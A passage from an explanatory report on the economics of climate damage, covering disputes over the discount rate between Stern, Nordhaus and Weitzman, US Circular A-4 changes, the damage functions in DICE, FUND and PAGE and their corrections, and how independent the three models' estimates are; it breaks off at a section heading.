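Supporters of the descriptive approach also argue that economists should not impose their own ethics on the public. Weitzman complained that Cline and Nicholas Stern, who led the Stern Review, had relied on "philosopher-king" judgments instead of trying to learn how impatient ordinary people are.

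The prescriptive case begins with Ramsey, who called discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later "ethically indefensible". Stern's team largely agreed. They set δ at 0.1 percent a year only to allow for the chance that a catastrophe would wipe out humanity, which implies an almost 10 percent chance of extinction over a century. On this view, market returns are the wrong evidence because they show how living people trade their own present against their own future. The people who will suffer most from climate change are not yet born and can't take part in any market.

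The Oxford philosopher John Broome goes further, arguing in *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025) that cost-benefit analysis is applied ethics. He says Nordhaus and Weitzman both denied that economics rests on ethics and wanted to take values from the public's preferences. Broome seems right that ethics is unavoidable here, because deferring to the public's preferences is itself an ethical position, and so is letting today's savers speak for people two centuries from now. But deferring to the public is a respectable position in a democracy, so Broome's point does not show that Nordhaus chose the wrong discount rate.

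### The dispute over the Stern Review

Stern's team concluded that the world should cut emissions sharply and immediately, whereas most earlier economic studies had favored small cuts that grew over time. Weitzman traced the difference to discounting by calculating whether it is worth giving up 1 percent of GDP now to prevent damage worth 5 percent of GDP a century from now. The benefit is about 4.5 times the cost with Stern's values, but about a tenth of the cost with growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of 6 percent.

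Because Stern sets η to 1, growth doesn't change how much a given percentage loss of future GDP counts today. Growth makes 5 percent of GDP worth more dollars in a century than it is now, but it also raises the discount rate through ηg, and when η is 1 the two effects cancel. Only δ is left to reduce the value of future damage. Stern's δ is just 0.1 percent, so losing 5 percent of GDP in a century counts almost as much as losing 5 percent now.

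Nordhaus replied in the September 2007 issue of the *Journal of Economic Literature*, which also carried Weitzman's review. He argued that "the Review's radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting", a line quoted in *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), a defense of Stern. To test this claim, he ran DICE with his own parameters and then with Stern's. The best carbon price for 2015 rose from $35 to $360 per ton of carbon, or from about $10 to $98 per ton of carbon dioxide.

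In a third run, Nordhaus kept Stern's near-zero impatience but raised η to about 3, so that the model again matched market returns. The carbon price fell back to almost exactly its original level. A modeler can therefore fully accept Ramsey's ethical argument and still reach Nordhaus's policy. Weitzman made the same point with the formula alone, since a δ of zero, an η of 3 and growth of 2 percent also give 6 percent. The choice of η deserves some of the attention that has gone to whether impatience is immoral.

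Nordhaus also offered a thought experiment. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will cost the world 0.1 percent of its consumption every year from 2200 onward. By Stern's method, people today should be willing to pay up to 56 percent of one year's world consumption to remove it. Many readers will find this absurd. A defender of Stern could answer that the total loss is enormous because it affects every later generation. But even readers who accept that answer may hesitate to ask a poorer generation to give up so much for much richer ones.

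An η of 1 is hard to defend for two further reasons. Weitzman calculated that in a simple model, a family that plans for its descendants would save nearly all of its income under Stern's parameters, which no one does. He also found that Stern's team treated inequality inconsistently. They stressed that climate change hurts the poor most, which suggests a high η, but their formal analysis used a low η, which gives little weight to later generations being richer. Dasgupta, who largely accepted Stern's δ, also thought the η too low.

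The standard version of DICE and the IWG were also inconsistent. They used the greater wealth of future people as a reason to discount their losses, but gave no extra weight to losses in poor countries. By the same reasoning, at an η of 2 or 3, a dollar lost by someone with a tenth of the average income should count 100 or 1,000 times as much as one lost by someone with the average income.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2007), the Stern team's reply to critics of the Review, argued that they misunderstood what a highly aggregated economic model can contribute to a question involving deep uncertainty, ethics and the very long run, and that they paid too much attention to a small part of the Review. The second point is fair, since most of the Review did not rest on PAGE. But it is a weaker defense of the headline claim that the benefits of early action far exceed the costs, because checking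 that claim requires some explicit calculation.

Economists had long disputed the discount rates used with these models. Cline argued for a rate of 1.5 percent in 1992, the year Nordhaus published DICE, and Nordhaus replied to him more than a decade before the Stern Review. Weitzman made the narrower complaint that the power of the discount rate was a "little secret" that specialists in climate economics knew and other economists did not appreciate enough.

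### Right for the wrong reasons

Weitzman rejected Stern's parameters but thought Stern's conclusion might still be right. His first reason was that there is no single market return. Short-term government debt had paid about 1 percent a year after inflation, and stocks about 7 percent. The higher rate is appropriate if the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall with the rest of the economy, because the investment is then as risky as stocks. Otherwise, the investment works like insurance and the lower rate is appropriate.

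Most integrated assessment models treat damage as a percentage of output, which ties it tightly to the economy and implies the higher rate. Weitzman considered this a by-product of choosing convenient algebra. Warming mainly harms what he called the "outdoor" part of life, such as farming, coasts and wild nature, which may depend little on progress in computing or medicine. If damage is half tied to the economy, his formula gives a rate of 1.7 percent for effects a century away, close to Stern's figure.

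A more awkward problem for the descriptive approach is that economists can't easily work backward from observed market returns to people's real attitudes to time and wealth. With ordinary parameter values, the Ramsey formula, extended to include risk, predicts returns of 5.9 percent on safe assets and 6 percent on stocks. To match the actual returns of 1 and 7 percent, Weitzman had to set δ at 151 percent a year and η at 150, values that nobody believes.

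Weitzman's other reason was the small chance of catastrophe. He used the IPCC's 2007 projections to put the chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century at very roughly 3 percent. People have no experience of such a world, so they must guess both how likely it is and how bad it would be. Weitzman showed that when people estimate the spread of possible growth rates from limited data, very bad outcomes remain probable enough to dominate the calculation. In his example, the expected value of one extra unit of guaranteed future consumption becomes infinite, which in principle outweighs any effect of discounting.

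Policymakers can't set a budget using an infinite value, so the result is more useful as a warning than as a method. Weitzman used it to argue that climate policy should resemble buying insurance. He favored steadily rising emission cuts, research into early signs of disaster and a new decision in ten or twenty years, but did not endorse Stern's program. He thought uncertainty about the discount rate justified using a rate of perhaps 2 to 4 percent, between Stern's and his critics'.

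### Why the discount rate should fall over time

Suppose an economist thinks 1.4 percent and 6 percent are equally likely to be the right discount rate. To find the expected present value of the damage, the economist should calculate the present value at each rate and average the two results, rather than discount at the average rate of 3.7 percent. The last column below gives the single rate that would produce that average present value, which economists call the certainty-equivalent rate.

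| $100 of damage | Value at 1.4 percent | Value at 6 percent | Average value | Certainty-equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years away | $87.02 | $55.84 | $71.43 | 3.4 percent |
| 50 years away | $49.90 | $5.43 | $27.66 | 2.6 percent |
| 100 years away | $24.90 | $0.29 | $12.60 | 2.1 percent |
| 200 years away | $6.20 | Under $0.01 | $3.10 | 1.8 percent |

The certainty-equivalent rate falls because the 6 percent case contributes less and less to the expected value. After a century, nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that 1.4 percent is right. Over very long periods, the rate approaches the lowest one the economist considers possible.

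The result holds only if the uncertainty is lasting. If the rate jumped at random every year, high and low years would largely cancel out and the certainty-equivalent rate would barely decline. The French economist Christian Gollier also noticed that averaging the future values of an investment, instead of the present values of damage, makes the rate rise over time. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman resolved this puzzle by accounting for how much people would value extra consumption in each case. They agreed that if the uncertainty has a permanent component, the rate should decline toward its lowest possible value.

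Several governments have adopted declining rates. In 2003 the British Treasury's appraisal manual, the *Green Book*, set a rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, falling in steps to 1 percent after 300 years. The Treasury built the starting rate from the Ramsey formula, with an impatience term of 1.5 percent, an η of 1 and growth of 2 percent. France followed in 2005 with a rate of 4 percent that declines toward 2 percent. Denmark (in 2013) and Norway (in 2014) adopted schedules that fell from 4 to 2 percent.

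In 2010, seven years after Britain adopted its schedule, the IWG still held each of its discount rates constant up to 2300, even though its lowest rate drew on research into uncertain interest rates.

### Circular A-4, 2003 to 2025

Most US agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, which OMB issued in September 2003. It told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent. OMB calculated the 3 percent rate from what ten-year government bonds had paid after inflation over the previous 30 years. The 7 percent rate was the average pre-tax return on private capital. For rules with important effects on later generations, agencies could add a calculation at a rate below 3 percent.

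Bond returns then fell for most of two decades, but OMB kept the 3 percent rate. In April 2023 it published a draft revision for public comment that proposed 1.7 percent, based on the latest 30 years of bond returns. The final version, dated 9 November 2023, raised this to 2 percent after OMB changed how it measured inflation. OMB also dropped the 7 percent rate, added a schedule that declines from 2 percent for effects before 2080 to 1.1 percent for the most distant ones, and promised to update the rates every three years. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that the revision also explained when agencies may count a rule's global effects.

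OMB reached 2 percent by the descriptive approach, using much the same method as in 2003 with newer data. Its new rate was closer to Stern's 1.4 percent than to the 4.5 to 5.5 percent that Nordhaus's 2008 parameters imply, although OMB made no ethical argument against impatience. So the descriptive approach does not always produce a high rate. The result depends heavily on whether the economist uses returns on bonds or stocks, and from which decades.

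The revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so in February. On 8 April, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, replaced the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programs with the October 1992 version.

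*Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, reports an objection that the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act limits how OMB may change such guidance. Whether or not that objection holds, the economic case for the reversal is weak. The 2003 rate of 3 percent came from bond returns between the 1970s and the early 2000s, and a government that wants to follow the market has no obvious reason to prefer old returns to recent ones. Raising the rate from 2 to 3 percent cuts the present value of damage a century away by more than 60 percent, and raising it from 2 to 7 percent cuts it by more than 99 percent.

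### An error that exaggerated the effect of the rate

How much the discount rate matters also depends on when a model projects the damage will happen. *The climate in climate economics* (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2022) found that DICE-2016, a later version than any the IWG used, had this timing wrong.

Researchers compared the climate equations in DICE-2016 with results from much larger climate models. One test followed a sudden release of 100 billion tons of carbon into the air, and another followed the temperature after an instant quadrupling of carbon dioxide. DICE-2016 failed both tests because its carbon cycle left too much carbon dioxide in the air and its temperature responded too slowly. It did much better in two more realistic tests, one with gradual increases in carbon dioxide and one with standard emission scenarios, apparently because the two errors partly offset each other.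 But it still warmed far too much in the scenario with the deepest emission cuts.

Compared with a corrected version, DICE-2016 produces too little warming in the first decades and too much after about a century, so whether its SCC is too low or too high depends on the discount rate. A high rate makes the SCC too low because it gives most weight to the early decades, while a low rate makes it too high by giving more weight to the distant future.

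Folini and her co-authors measured this with a discount rate net of economic growth, because damage in the model grows with the economy. At a net rate of about 4 percent, the SCC in DICE-2016 was about 20 percent lower than in the corrected version. At about 1 percent, it was about 30 percent higher. Lowering the net rate from 4 to 1 percent therefore multiplied the SCC by a factor roughly 60 percent larger in DICE-2016 than in the corrected version. At intermediate rates, the two versions gave similar values, so someone who ran the model only with its standard settings could easily have missed the problem.

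The finding also affects the argument over η. When Folini and colleagues varied η between 0.5 and 2 in DICE-2016, the SCC changed by more than 50 percent, but the model's climate error exaggerated the differences. Economists who used the model to show how much ethical choices matter therefore overstated the effect of those choices on the SCC.

An earlier study by Simon Dietz and others had recommended replacing the climate modules in economic models, but Folini and her co-authors showed that new parameter values were enough to correct the one in DICE. Nordhaus and his collaborators chose replacement instead. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2023) reports that a trial version of DICE-2023 uses parts of FaIR, a simple climate model that climate scientists developed.

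The discount rate still has a large effect on the SCC in the corrected model. The results for DICE-2016 do not directly measure any error in the federal values, because the earlier versions had different climate parameters. But they show that anyone with the code and some standard climate data could have found a substantial fault in the best-known of these models, and that fully diagnosing it took about five years.

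### What theory can settle

Theory can rule out some combinations of assumptions. Once an economist has chosen δ, η and a growth forecast, the formula determines r. The IWG departed from this by using the same rates for scenarios with different economic growth, although the formula gives a higher rate when growth is faster. Theory also shows that an economist who is unsure which of several lasting rates is right should average the present values they produce instead of the rates themselves, and that risky and safe benefits need different rates.

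Evidence can help with other parts. Future growth is a matter of fact, although no one can forecast it well two centuries ahead. Whether climate damage will rise and fall with the economy is also partly a matter of fact.

Evidence cannot establish how much the well-being of people in 2200 should count today. Surveys and market data can show how impatient people are, but not whether government policy should reflect that impatience when other people will bear the consequences. This view extends beyond supporters of strict climate policy. *How should we value future*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the weight on future well-being a purely ethical choice and describes the models' results as fragile to changes in the discount rate. The choice of η is also ethical, at least when η measures how much a loss to a poor person should count compared with a loss to a rich one.

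That leaves a limited range of defensible rates. To use 7 percent for damage two centuries away, an official would have to be almost certain that the right rate isn't much lower, and neither market data nor ethics supports that certainty. Choosing between 2 and 4 percent is much harder to settle by argument, and for damage a century away the choice changes the present value by a factor of seven.

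## Damage functions: tracing the numbers to their sources

The theory of discounting takes future damage as given. The federal SCC relied on the equations in DICE, FUND and PAGE to estimate the size of that damage. Most of these equations are short, and many of their numbers go back to a small group of estimates from the 1990s.

### Three damage functions

The simplest is in DICE-2016R, the version of DICE that Nordhaus released in 2016:

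D = 0.00236 × T²

D is the share of the world's annual output that warming destroys, and T is warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times. The loss is 2.1 percent of output at 3°C and 8.5 percent at 6°C. According to EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, the version of DICE used for the later federal estimates had two quadratic functions, one for temperature and one for sea level.

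Climate damage in DICE reduces each year's output but does not slow the growth of technology or population. If output grows by 2 percent a year, losing 8.5 percent of it sets the economy back by only about four and a half years.

FUND has no single curve and instead adds up its sector functions across all regions. The farming function alone has three parts:

- The speed of warming causes a loss, because farmers need time to adjust.
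- The level of warming brings a gain until a region passes its best temperature for crops, and a loss after that.
- Extra carbon dioxide fertilizes crops, though each further increase helps less.

Warming also cuts heating bills, quickly at first and then more slowly, while cooling bills rise faster and faster. FUND's SCC is negative at a 5 percent discount rate because of these early gains.

In PAGE, the basic form for most damage is

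D = w × (T / 3)^p

where w is the loss at about 3°C and p sets how steeply damage rises from there. Hope treats both as uncertain. In PAGE09, each run draws p from a range of 1.5 to 3, with 2 the most likely value. Doubling the warming therefore multiplies the damage by anything from 2.8 to 8.

Hope then adds the chance of a "discontinuity", an abrupt loss from an event such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Once warming passes a threshold, most likely 3°C, each further degree raises that chance by about 20 percentage points. A discontinuity costs between 5 and 25 percent of GDP. Runs that combine a high exponent with a discontinuity help explain PAGE's long tail of high damage.

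### Two curves that agree where the data lie

Weitzman showed how little the evidence restricts the shape of the curve. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), he took a quadratic very close to the one in DICE and added a second, much steeper term:

D = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The steep term hardly matters at 2°C, but above about 4°C it dominates. The two formulas give these losses:

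| Warming | DICE-2016R | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 2°C | 0.9 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 3°C | 2.1 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 4°C | 3.8 percent | 8.9 percent |
| 5°C | 5.9 percent | 25 percent |
| 6°C | 8.5 percent | 50 percent |

Up to 3°C, the DICE and Weitzman curves differ by less than 1 percent of output, far less than published estimates differ from one another. At 6°C, Weitzman's curve gives a loss about six times that in DICE. Only evidence from much warmer conditions could decide between them, and there is very little. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner (2017) collected estimates of global damage and found only eight for warming above 3°C. Three of the five above 4°C looked like extrapolations from lower temperatures.

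Weitzman's figure for 6°C was a guess. He set the far end of his curve, a 99 percent loss at 12°C, from how much heat and humidity the human body can survive. Nordhaus extended a parabola beyond the range of most of the estimates behind it. Above 4°C, both curves are therefore based on judgment about what such a world would be like.

The choice of curve affects the SCC less than one might expect from the last row of the table. Howard and Sterner calculated that about two-thirds of the SCC in the 2013 version of DICE comes from damage during this century, before most scenarios reach temperatures that high. The choice matters much more when the discount rate is low or the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide.

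### From a table of sectors to DICE-2016R

Nordhaus made the first of these estimates in 1991 by grouping sectors of the US economy according to how much they depend on the climate. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) quote his reasoning at length in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*. He put 3 percent of national output in highly sensitive sectors, such as farming and forestry, and another 10 percent in moderately sensitive ones. He expected climate change to have almost no effect on the remaining 87 percent, which included manufacturing, trade, finance and government.

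Nordhaus could quantify a loss of about a quarter of 1 percent of US income from 3°C of warming. He raised this to about 1 percent of world income to allow for what he had left out, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc". His hunch was that the loss was unlikely to exceed 2 percent.

Nordhaus was open about how rough his first estimate of 1 percent was. But three-quarters of it was an allowance for what he could not measure, and later versions of DICE stayed fairly close to his hunch. The loss at 3°C was 1.3 percent of output in the original DICE, 2.5 percent in the 2008 version, 2.4 percent in 2013, 2.1 percent in 2016 and 2.0 percent in 2018. The later estimates may be close to his hunch because it was a good one or because they were not independent of it.

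In the 1990s, Samuel Fankhauser, Tol and others developed Nordhaus's approach into a method called enumeration. The economist estimates the physical harm to each sector and region, puts a price on it and adds up the results. According to Keen and colleagues, 11 of the 18 studies in the IPCC's 2014 review of damage estimates used this method. Howard and Sterner found that even the most recent enumerations relied on data from the 1990s.

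Tol reviewed this literature in 2009 in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He plotted 14 estimates of global damage against temperature and fitted a quadratic curve. The curve showed gains from mild warming that peaked at about 1.1°C and became losses at a little over 2°C.

For the 2013 version of his model, DICE-2013R, Nordhaus stopped adding up damage sector by sector and instead fitted a curve to estimates from Tol's survey. He then added 25 percent for harms the studies had omitted.

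### Tol's corrections

Two estimates in the survey, both made with PAGE by Hope or a co-author, had lost their minus signs, so harm appeared as benefit. In *Correction and Update*, Tol (2014) blamed "gremlins" for the errors and added two estimates he had overlooked and five newer ones.

With these changes, the fitted curve no longer showed a gain from mild warming, and it became much flatter at high temperatures. Good Authority's *The gremlins did it?* (2014) reports that the loss at 5°C shrank from about 15 percent to 6 percent. Tol took this as a reason to be less pessimistic about extreme warming. But his original data stopped at little more than 3°C, so the earlier 15 percent came from extending the parabola beyond the data.

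The correction contained errors too. Retraction Watch's *Second correx for controversial paper on the financial benefits of climate change* reports that the journal published a second notice after several people pointed out more problems. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics, who had pressed for the corrections, writes in HuffPost UK's *Significant Errors in Study Suggesting Global Warming is Good for the World* that a *Spectator* cover story had used the 2009 paper to argue that climate change was good for the world. He adds that a late draft of the IPCC's 2014 report repeated the claim about mild warming, which the IPCC removed before publication. Ward was involved in the dispute, but the journal's notices support his main point.

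Outsiders also had trouble checking how Tol had combined regional results into global figures. Ward says in CCCEP's *Errors in estimates of the aggregate economic impacts of climate change* that he requested the calculations from the editor of another journal, which had published a 2013 paper by Tol. The editor did not have them and referred him to Tol.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to fitting a single curve to these estimates in *A whole fleet of gremlins* (2014). Tol had treated each estimate as a measurement of the same underlying relationship plus random error, but each came from a model with its own damage curve. A gain of 2.3 percent at 1°C and a loss of more than 11 percent at 3.2°C may therefore simply reflect different models. Gelman also noticed that the 2.3 percent gain, the only clearly positive estimate once the sign errors were corrected, was Tol's own. The sign errors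 in other estimates had made it look less unusual.

The dropped signs were plain errors, and a correction took five years to appear. But they did not reach the federal SCC through DICE, because the IWG never used a later version than the 2010 one, in which Nordhaus had added up damage sector by sector.

Nordhaus acknowledged the problems with Tol's survey. For DICE-2016R, he and Andrew Moffat searched the literature themselves and checked each estimate against its source, which was an improvement on relying on Tol's table. In their 2017 paper they put the loss at about 2 percent of income at 3°C, again including an extra 25 percent, and found no sign that damage suddenly accelerates. But they had so few estimates above 3°C that they could hardly have detected an acceleration there.

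### Counting the same estimate more than once

Howard and Sterner thought the deeper fault in these surveys was that several entries can come from one original estimate, because economists often update their own earlier figures or calibrate a new model to someone else's. Of the 13 studies behind the curve in DICE-2013R, five were by Nordhaus and four were by the other two main modelers. Treating related estimates as independent makes the average look more certain than it is. It also lowers the average if the older estimates, which economists have had longer to reuse, are lower.

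To test this, Howard and Sterner assembled 49 estimates, ten of them by Nordhaus, from 41 studies. They excluded six for reasons such as an arbitrary cap on damage, then removed duplicates from the remaining 43. An estimate counted as a duplicate if the same author had produced a newer one by the same method, or if it drew on an estimate already in the set. This left 26 estimates, and the average loss rose from 6.3 to 9.5 percent of GDP.

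They then excluded the five estimates for warming above 4°C and fitted a quadratic to the other 21. Their regression accounted for differences in what the studies covered, such as whether a study counted only market losses or included catastrophes. At 3°C, they put non-catastrophic damage at 7 to 8 percent of GDP, compared with 2.4 percent in DICE-2013R. Including catastrophes raised the estimate to 9 to 10 percent. Removing duplicates was the largest reason for the increase, ahead of adding new studies.

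Replacing Nordhaus's damage function with this one made the SCC in DICE-2013R three to four times as high. The central estimate for 2015 was $68 per ton, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $16 to $132. That interval did not include the uncertainty within each underlying study.

The correction is sound in principle, because repeating an estimate adds no new information, but its size is less certain. The preferred regression has five explanatory variables and only 21 observations. When Howard and Sterner put the high-temperature estimates back, the range for non-catastrophic damage at 3°C widened to 4 to 8 percent. Deciding what counts as a duplicate also takes judgment, and removing older enumerative estimates gives more weight to newer methods, which tend to find greater damage.

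In a later survey of the same literature, Tol replied that Howard and Sterner had misread some papers and had themselves counted some estimates twice. He also objected that they had combined studies of long-run climate with studies of year-to-year weather, which he analyzes separately. A more recent version of Howard and Sterner's analysis, with a larger dataset, estimates that 3°C of warming would cause non-catastrophic damage of 3.2 to 9.2 percent of GDP. The low end of that range is still above Nordhaus's estimate, but much closer to it than their first result was.

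Howard and Sterner note in *Between Two Worlds* (2022) that Nordhaus used both their damage function and his own in his 2019 Nobel paper. The EPA used theirs in its 2023 estimates. Howard (2026), in slides for a workshop in Gothenburg, finds that the gap remains in the newest surveys, by Tol and by Nordhaus and Lint Barrage. Economists who read much the same literature can still differ by a factor of three or more about the damage at 3°C, the temperature with the most estimates.

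### A misread survey and a missing rationale

Nordhaus defended the smooth curve in DICE partly by citing a 2008 survey of climate tipping points by Timothy Lenton and others. He wrote in the DICE manual that a damage function without sharp thresholds was consistent with the survey. In his 2013 book *The Climate Casino*, he wrote that the survey had found no critical tipping point with a time horizon of less than 300 years until warming reached at least 3°C.

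But Lenton, who is also one of Keen's co-authors, had named Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet as the greatest threats, with thresholds between 0.5°C and 2°C. In the same survey, he warned that smooth projections could give society a false sense of security. The 300-year figure was how long the Greenland ice would take to melt after passing its threshold, and Nordhaus had treated it as a reason not to worry about the threshold yet.

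This was an error, but its effect on the SCC is hard to judge. Damage from an ice sheet occurs as it melts, and at a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss three centuries away has almost no present value. In other work, Lenton ranked the loss of Arctic summer sea ice lowest in impact among eight tipping points, though he cautioned that most tipping points would rank high compared with other effects of climate change.

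Earlier versions of DICE also included more catastrophic damage than later ones. Keen and colleagues report that Nordhaus once valued avoiding a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation at 1 percent of world GDP for 3°C of warming. That was about half of his total damage, even though he gave the collapse only a 0.6 percent chance. The 2010 version that US officials used still had an explicit allowance for catastrophe. DICE-2013R replaced it with Tol's survey and the extra 25 percent.

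An appendix to the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) reports that the committee could find no documentation giving scientific reasons for the probability distributions in PAGE's damage function. Hope had described the model's structure in several papers but had not made the code public. The committee also found that Hope had calibrated PAGE09 on damage estimates from the other models, and it advised the IWG to allow for the overlap when averaging such a model with its sources.

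Hope's numbers could be right despite the lack of documented reasons, and his wide ranges may represent the uncertainty better than Nordhaus's single curve does. But the IWG was setting a federal value, and PAGE, the model with the most influence on its average, had the damage assumptions that outsiders were least able to check. The National Academies criticized the other two models as well, asking for better justification of DICE's quadratic functions and of FUND's functions for farming, energy use and deaths.

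### Judgments about outdoor work and warm places

Keen, a longtime critic of mainstream economics, and his co-authors argue that all these estimates are unscientific and that governments should not use DICE at all. Much of their case concerns two assumptions that are more like judgments than errors.

Nordhaus assumed that climate change mainly affects work that depends on the weather. Keen and colleagues object that fires and floods destroy factories and offices too, that nobody can run a factory in a place too hot to live in, and that manufacturers need energy and raw materials from outside. A sector's share of GDP is also a poor guide to what people would lose without it. If every farm and forest in Nordhaus's most sensitive group stopped producing, adding up the lost output would put the loss at about 3 percent of US income, because that is what people pay for the output while it is plentiful.

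At 2 or 3°C, Nordhaus's assumption is defensible as a first approximation for a rich country that can import food and cool its offices. He was also writing about direct effects over the next 50 to 75 years. The assumption is much less plausible at 6°C, yet DICE uses the same curve there.

The other assumption is that economists can learn about a warmer future by comparing warm and cold places today. They measure how income or prices vary with temperature across regions, then assume that a degree of warming would change a region's income or prices by the same amount as a one-degree difference between regions. Because people in warm places have already adapted, the comparison includes the benefits of air conditioning or different crops, while studies of year-to-year weather leave little time for adaptation. The drawback, as Decker objected, is that warm and cold places differ in more than temperature.

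Keen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with US states, where a quadratic in temperature explains only 10 percent of the variation in income per person. Alaska and Maryland are about equally rich despite very different climates. Tol has used that comparison to argue that climate is not a main cause of wealth. Keen and colleagues reply that trade hides how much income depends on climate, since people in Alaska and Florida can both buy grain from Iowa. If Iowa's climate came to resemble Florida's, farmers further north could not simply replace the lost grain, because their topsoil is poorer.

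They are right that comparing regions in one stable climate can't capture a change that affects every region at once. It also can't capture conditions that no inhabited region has yet experienced, such as long periods of heat and humidity that would kill a healthy person within hours. This is an argument for much wider error bars, especially above 3°C, but it doesn't establish the right number. An agency that followed their advice and discarded the estimates would still need a value for a ton of carbon dioxide.

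### What the models leave out

In *Omitted Damages*, written for a joint project of two environmental groups and a New York University institute, Howard lists harms that the three models left out or covered poorly. These harms include wildfire, ocean acidification, crop pests, violent conflict, mass migration and slower economic growth. Because the models in effect count them as zero, he argues that the federal value of $37 for a ton emitted in 2015 was a lower bound.

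Nordhaus in effect replied by adding 25 percent to the damages in later versions of DICE, to cover those that economists had not yet priced. He had no data from which to calculate that figure, but any other, including zero, would also have been a guess. The unpriced damages could easily exceed a quarter of the priced ones.

Still, the list shows that $37 was too low only if the models were roughly right about the harms they did include, and some of those estimates might have been too high. Howard also cites results from PAGE09 in which tipping points matter as much to the SCC as ordinary economic damage, so at least one of the three models already gave large weight to a risk that critics often say is missing. His case is strongest for slower economic growth, because DICE and the others mostly subtract a share of each year's output, whereas a small reduction in the growth rate would compound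 into a much larger loss over a century.

### Catastrophic tails

In 2009 Weitzman developed the warning about catastrophe from his review of Stern into a formal result that he called the dismal theorem. It depends on two conditions:

1. The probability of extreme warming falls slowly as the warming gets larger, which statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman argued that limited data always leave such a tail. He very roughly put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5 percent and above 20°C at 1 percent.
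2. An extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as people's consumption falls toward zero.

To find the expected benefit of preventing warming, an economist multiplies the harm in each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the total has no limit. The economist can make the total finite by assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum, but the answer then depends heavily on that minimum, and there is no evidence for what it should be.

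Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under these special conditions. Taken literally, the second condition implies that society should give up nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of extinction from any cause, such as an asteroid, but no society behaves that way. He concluded that nobody had yet shown that extreme outcomes dominate the economics of climate change.

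Nordhaus is more convincing about infinite expected losses, since people accept small risks of death every day. But Weitzman's concern does not depend on an infinite result. A 3 percent chance of 6°C would add about a quarter of 1 percent of output to expected damage under the DICE curve, and 1.5 percent under Weitzman's. An economist who runs DICE with high climate sensitivities to test whether extreme warming matters will therefore find a much smaller effect than with Weitzman's curve, and no data show which curve is right.

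### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, drew a harsher conclusion from the same lack of evidence. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he called the damage functions "completely ad hoc", with no basis in theory or data. Economic theory does not explain why damage should rise with the square of temperature rather than, say, the cube, and nobody has observed a modern economy after 5°C of global warming. Pindyck thought the models gave policymakers an illusion of precision, and he later surveyed experts about extreme outcomes instead.

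Pindyck is right that the damage functions lack a basis in theory. Nordhaus and Weitzman chose their exponents, and Hope gave his a range because he did not know its value. But Pindyck overstates the lack of data, at least for mild warming. The modelers drew on studies of crop yields, energy use, sea-level rise and health. Those studies were old and covered few countries, but they put some limits on estimates of the damage at 2 or 3°C. The limits are loose, as Nordhaus's dispute with Howard and Sterner shows.

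His objection fully applies above about 4°C of warming, where a modeler can do little more than choose a curve and explain the choice. Using a quadratic there is defensible if the modeler also reports the results from a steeper curve. Asking experts does not solve the problem, because they have no observations of such warming either.

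## Model comparisons and authorship studies: how independent the teams were

When the IWG gave DICE, FUND and PAGE equal weight, it treated them as three estimates of the same quantity. Averaging works well if the models' errors are independent, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the modelers relied on the same evidence, or on one another, all three models could be wrong in the same direction, and averaging would not help.

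### How many opinions three models are worth

Statisticians describe this problem with the effective number of independent estimates. Suppose that n estimates are equally reliable and that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that every estimate is wrong by the same amount. The average of the n estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

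n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For three models with a ρ of 0.7, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7), or 1.25, so the three together are worth little more than one.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to be from the true value. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance for n estimates is larger, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

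| ρ | Effective number, three models | Effective number, ten models | Spread between models, as a share of their typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 percent |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 84 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 71 percent |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 55 percent |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 32 percent |

The value of 0.7 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured ρ for the SCC models, and measuring it directly would require knowing the true SCC. The assumption that the models are equally reliable is also doubtful.

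Still, the formula is useful because it shows that adding more models of the same kind achieves little. At a ρ of 0.7, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than one and a half independent ones. The formula also shows why the gap between models is a poor guide to how wrong they are. An error that all the models share moves them together, so it never appears as disagreement. As the last column shows, at a ρ of 0.7 the spread between models is only a little over half of their typical error.

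### Identical inputs, different temperatures

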